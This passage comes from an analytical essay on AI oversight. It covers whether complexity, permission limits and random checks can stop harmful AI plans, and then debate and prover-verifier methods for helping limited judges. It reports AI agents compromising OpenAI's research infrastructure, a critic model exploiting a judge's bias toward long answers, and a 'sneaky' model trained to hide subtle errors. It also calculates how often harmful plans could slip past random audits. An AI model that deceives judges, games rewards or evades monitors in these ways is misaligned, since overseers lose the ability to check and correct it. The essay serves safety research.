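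The first objection applies only to the largest towers. Solving a ten-disk tower takes 1,023 moves, which would fit easily within the output limit, so the limit cannot explain failures at that size. The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it concerns.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, but it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of ways to arrange n pairs and a boat, 2^(2n+1), before excluding the unsafe ones. This comes to 2,048 for five pairs and about 3 × 10^60 for 100.

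The larger puzzle is easier because one rule solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the solver repeats this until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. The puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat takes only eleven crossings, but no such simple routine solves it.

Overseers could therefore make an environment enormous without making it difficult. Adding many separate obstacles has the same weakness, since a system can send copies of itself to deal with them in parallel. To hinder it, overseers would have to make the steps depend on each other in ways that no simple rule captures. Even then, the system may be reliable enough to get through. A model that made a mistake on 1% of crossings would complete all 197 only 14% of the time, so the model in the retest must have made mistakes much less often.

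### What AI agents could finish by late 2026

Practical tasks give a better idea of the difficulties a harmful plan would face. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score.

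In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Weeks after that prediction, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

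An agent can finish a week-long task without foreseeing the end when it starts, by working on one part at a time and correcting its mistakes. A time horizon therefore doesn't measure lookahead, and a system with short lookahead may still carry out a long plan. This undermines the proposal's basic premise.

Agents do much worse at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

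OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended more on the type of work than on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

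The most promising version of the proposal would therefore withhold feedback instead of adding steps. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has helped most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. If the purchasing agent couldn't find out whether payments had arrived, it would have trouble correcting a plan to divert them, but it would also have trouble doing its job, which depends on that information.

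### How long a margin of complexity would last

Suppose overseers make a harmful plan m times as long as a system's horizon, the length of tasks it can complete half the time. If the horizon doubles every T months, it will match the plan's length after T × log₂ m months. The table starts from a horizon of one working week and compares the recent pace with a doubling every seven months, which is close to the pace from 2019 to 2025.

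| Length of the harmful plan | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 working weeks | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 working weeks | 12 months | 23 months |
| 50 working weeks | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1,000 working weeks | 36 months | 70 months |

Making the plan twenty times as long, from 50 weeks to 1,000, gains the overseers only 16 months at the recent pace of AI progress. The delay protects them only if they use it to find a better safeguard.

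They would also want the plan to fail far more than half the time. METR's curve has roughly the form

p = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^s)

where p is the chance of success, L is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one fifth as long as H, which makes s about 0.86. To hold success to 1%, the plan then has to be about 200 times as long as H, or four years of a person's work. A year later, at the recent pace, the same plan would succeed about 7% of the time, and after two years about 35%. This stretches the curve far beyond the tasks METR has measured, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the protection starts to erode long before the horizon reaches the plan's full length.

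An AI system is more likely to succeed if it can make several attempts. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are less independent. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third. Overseers would need to know which kind of task the harmful plan was, and they could not tell from its length alone.

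The pace could also increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the speedup. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a tenfold margin would last six months instead of twelve.

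### What overseers would need to know

Friedel knew roughly how close a loss had to be before his chess computer would give up material to delay it. Overseers have much less precise information. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated these measurements in November with longer tasks, but still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

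*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times contained a large systematic error. Overseers can therefore predict how quickly their margin will shrink more accurately than they can estimate its current size.

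Much larger differences appear between benchmarks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the lengths of task at which the same models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as those for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work inside Google. At the recent pace, a 33-fold difference is 18 months of progress. Some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses, but messy instructions and missing context probably explain much of the gap. A harmful plan could resemble either kind of work, since stealing a file is a well-defined software task and deceiving a department for a year is not.

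Length can also be a poor guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. An overseer who turned a two-minute step into a half-hour one would therefore create a lot of extra work for people and hardly slow the system.

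### Keeping a map that the system cannot learn

The overseers also have to work within the complexity they create. An organisation that constantly changes its approvals and records has to tell its staff about every change. The more people who know, the more likely the AI system is to find out, especially if it reads their messages. Leaving staff uninformed would lead to mistakes that are hard to distinguish from sabotage. If the AI system also writes the software or administers the network, it may know the environment better than its overseers do.

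A Go program that is no longer being trained can lose to the same trick indefinitely, but an AI agent can take notes, run tests and share what it learns with other copies. Developers may also train its successor on records of its work. Overseers can slow this learning by changing conditions faster than the system can learn them, though people are also slow to learn new procedures. Changes that follow a pattern stop working once the system recognises the pattern, as with the 100 pairs crossing the river.

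Complexity also makes useful work harder. In OpenAI's October figures, the success rate falls from 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If added complexity had the same effect as this doubling in length, overseers would lose about a quarter of the tasks that the agents had been completing unaided. This is only a rough guide because the two ranges contain different kinds of task. The loss might be acceptable if long harmful plans failed much more often as a result, but many harmful acts are short. Deleting a database or sending a secret to an outsider can take one step, and a complex environment offers little protection against such acts.

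### Simplifying instead

Overseers usually begin with an advantage, since they own the computers, issue the permissions and can stop the system. A chess player with extra material can trade pieces to reach positions where less can go wrong. Overseers can likewise simplify by granting the AI system fewer permissions, requiring reversible steps and assigning shorter tasks.

If a purchasing agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, it cannot send money to a new account, however far ahead it plans. Giving the agent fewer permissions also makes its plans easier to check. Ten kinds of action allow 10,000 four-step sequences, while three kinds allow 81, few enough for a person to examine them all.

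But the limit has to hold in practice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down its model-training service on July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Some training later resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks. Strict permissions also prevent useful work that nobody anticipated, such as paying a new supplier in an emergency.

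Overseers don't have to foresee every consequence of a step that can be reversed. If a bank holds each payment for two days, for example, they only have to notice a bad one within that time. But the hold also delays every legitimate payment by two days, and some actions, such as revealing a secret to an outsider, can't be undone.

Shorter tasks give people more chances to check the work. If a 40-hour task is divided into one-hour pieces, reviewing each piece for ten minutes takes a person 6 hours 40 minutes. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully required at least one human intervention anyway, according to Help Net Security. But as agents improve, frequent checks sacrifice more work that agents could do alone. A two-hour limit on task length would have ruled out the 13% of these longer tasks that agents could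 finish alone in March, and 35% by October.

A system can also carry out a plan across many short tasks if it keeps notes between them. Overseers can erase the notes, but then someone has to explain the background again at the start of each task.

Another drawback of simple surroundings is that the system can predict them too. Random checks can compensate for this without confusing anyone. If overseers examine 10% of actions at random and would recognise any harmful one they examined, a plan with 20 harmful steps has a 12% chance of escaping notice. The overseers need to keep only the timing of the checks secret. A plan with one harmful step would still escape 90% of the time, so the most damaging single actions need a firm limit or approval in advance.

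A developer that accepts these drawbacks alone may fall behind competitors that don't. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies in September 2026 to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Rules that applied to every developer would spread the burden of simplification more evenly but would not reduce it.

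## When the limited planner is the human judge

Overseers can restrict an AI system's tasks and permissions, but the system still decides how complicated its work is. The people who have to approve its plans, programs or arguments have short lookahead and little time. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one million tokens.

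The judge faces a problem similar to that of Leela's opponents in odds games, where the stronger planner complicated the position. Researchers have analyzed this problem most fully for debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

### Narrowing an argument to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate a question. The systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

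*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the hope with a large change to a computer program. One AI system, the writer, makes the change, and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value. The writer traces the calculation, and the critic disputes a step that uses a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the program.

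If each round halves the disputed part, ten rounds reduce an argument of 1,024 steps to one step, and twenty rounds do the same for about a million. A game program has to consider many branches to search that far, but the judge follows only the one the debaters choose. This works only if the honest debater knows which half contains the flaw. The original theoretical results avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power.

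### A flaw that nobody can locate

*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose a debater has to argue that an unsafe bridge is safe. The debater claims that the steel came from a good batch, and that if it did, the bridge is safe. Exactly one of these claims is false. If the batch was good, the second is false, and if it was bad, the first is. The debater doesn't need to know which. Barnes and Christiano show that a debater can keep splitting each claim in the same way. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. If the debater always picks supporting claims that are about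 as likely to be true as false, each of the 1,024 looks about 99.9% likely to be true.

The honest debater can only reply that there must be a flaw somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, almost any step the judge checks will be sound.

Random checks can catch a plan with many harmful steps, but they are unlikely to find a single flaw. A judge who checks 50 of the 1,024 steps has a 4.9% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that judges can trust arguments that are short enough to check or that still hold if a few steps are wrong, but not long arguments in which every step matters.

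In a debate, obfuscation means deliberately making an argument more complex to defeat the judge. It can work even when the two debaters are equally strong, because it depends on the judge's limits and on the honest debater's inability to find the error.

Honest arguments can also be too demanding for a judge. Two such arguments about physics already had about 30 steps each when the debaters had expanded less than half of the steps. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

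Barnes and Christiano do not claim that every obfuscated argument is convincing. In one of their examples, a quick test shows that a huge number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the number has no factors below some point and none above it. The honest side might then persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. But they found no such feature in the physics arguments. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about how much the problem matters in practice, and calls for testing this with collections of difficult solutions that have known flaws.

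### Letting the critic be uncertain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. In their version, prover-estimator debate, the two systems have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
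4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a step that a person can judge.

The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly predicts the error's direction. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. The prover therefore earns very little from obfuscation.

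The method depends on stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. If a conclusion needs all three of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 3. If all three are true but any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results for a debate with d levels of splitting. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns on average at least

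1 / ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, on nearly all questions. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

(share of correct answers) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where more computation by the estimator makes η smaller. The second result does not require stability, so an honest estimator can still hold its own against an obfuscated argument.

Stability also determines how many debates training needs. Getting a useful signal takes roughly ρ^d debates, ignoring constant factors, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, that is 243 debates if all three subclaims are necessary and about eight if any two are enough.

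The estimator's computation grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but over a billion for ten, so the prover can split an argument into only a few parts at a time. The guarantees also cover only average rewards, so the judge can still get some questions wrong. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the proof.

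A theorem about the best available strategies does not guarantee that training will find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implemented the whole protocol with language models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still found misaligned incentives.

### How well debate helps real judges

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises two early studies in which short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A later study found that strong human debaters helped, but GPT-4 debaters did not.

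More recent studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and included judges with mainstream views and judges with sceptical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer before and after the debate or consultancy.

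| Study | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved people's judgments in both studies, while consultancy did not. But in the second study, where guessing would be right half the time, judges still got more than 40% of the answers wrong after the debate. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

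Each debater in Carro and colleagues' study had three turns of up to 100 words, which leaves little room for an argument with a thousand steps. The results are good evidence that an opposing speaker helps people, but they provide little evidence about obfuscation.

Weaker AI models could act as judges where people are too slow. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

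Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) help explain such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Compared with consultancy, debate improved a balanced measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, once a critic had spoken, the judges checked much less and merely summarised the disagreement. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so further rounds may only give the judge more to read.

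In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers.

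In preliminary runs, the critic began writing much longer responses and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Accuracy collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 150 words. Even then, the critic used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic" flaw. The limit reduces the advantage of length, but it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

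### Complexity without intent

A system can become hard to check even when it gains nothing from confusing people. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers, so it had no incentive to mislead readers. The model became more accurate. But its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

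The evidence for deliberate obscurity is less direct. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, people had to defend wrong answers, so the experiments show that a capable debater can use the tactic, but not that AI systems adopt it by themselves. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to overwhelm its judge with long responses, but it was exploiting another AI model's bias in a game that rewarded winning.

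Kirchner and colleagues also trained a "sneaky" model to give wrong answers that a checking model would accept. Early in training, its solutions often had several obvious errors. Later ones were mostly sound, with a subtle flaw such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. People became worse at spotting the errors as training continued, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. An AI system may therefore mislead a judge more effectively with a clear argument than with a complicated one.

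The remedy depends on why the output is obscure. If obscurity is a side effect of rewarding only correct answers, developers can reward clarity too. If the system gains from misleading the judge, it can learn to do so in whatever style the judge finds clear, so the judge also needs a critic or another way to check the content.

### Training a system to be easy to follow

Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game to make solutions easier to check. They alternated between training a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions and training a larger one, the prover, to write solutions for it. The prover was rewarded most for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. By the end, people could check the helpful solutions just as well as the original model's,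 even though the trained model was much more accurate.

The model trained for legibility was still less accurate than the model trained only on correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts this "legibility tax" at 20 percentage points, with accuracy of 60% rather than 80%. The method also depended on the gap in training compute between the prover and the verifier. It worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, but a ten-thousandth led to unstable training and poor legibility. Legibility may therefore be harder to train if future systems are much further ahead of their judges.

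Kim and Lee used one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution as an explanation that a verifier could check. The translator kept the original answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy with the translator was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. But they did not test whether people found the explanations easier to check. The translator also had to preserve only the answer, so its explanation could differ from the solver's reasoning.

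Chess experiments measure more directly whether a weaker player can continue from a stronger one's decisions. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired strong engines with Maia, a model set to imitate people rated about 1100. A coin toss before each move decided which partner would play it. One of the strong engines looked two plies ahead, considered every combination of players who might make those moves, and chose the move with the best average prospects.

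With a weak partner, this engine scored 66.5% against Leela and an identical partner, though it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Its moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances compared with 1.16. But they led to positions that its partner could handle better, so the partner's moves lost an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

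The engine also made the opposing weak player err more often. The same knowledge of what a weaker player finds difficult can therefore be used to help or confuse such a player. The engines had exact models of their partners, which were also programs, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work as well with people.

### Refusing what one cannot follow

A judge could reject any argument that is too complicated to check. If training rewards only approved work, this rule also gives the system an incentive to write clear arguments. Prover-estimator debate applies a version of the rule, because a prover with an unstable argument loses on average even if its conclusion is true.

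A judge who rejects every proposal they cannot follow also rejects correct work. Suppose a system makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are good and 10 are harmful, and the judge cannot follow 30 of the good ones and 8 of the harmful ones. Refusing all 38 is worthwhile only if an average harmful proposal does at least 3.75 times as much damage as a good one does good. The other two harmful proposals may still get through. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions have no justification that is short or robust enough to check. Experts can be rightly confident from long experience even when they cannot explain every step to a layperson.

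Refusal also depends on judges knowing when they have not understood. In Carro and colleagues' debates, human judges' confidence was a useful but imperfect guide. Their answers were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Keeping only those confident answers would have discarded more than 70% of the judgments.

For some arguments, judges may have an alternative to following every step or refusing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step being right, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.
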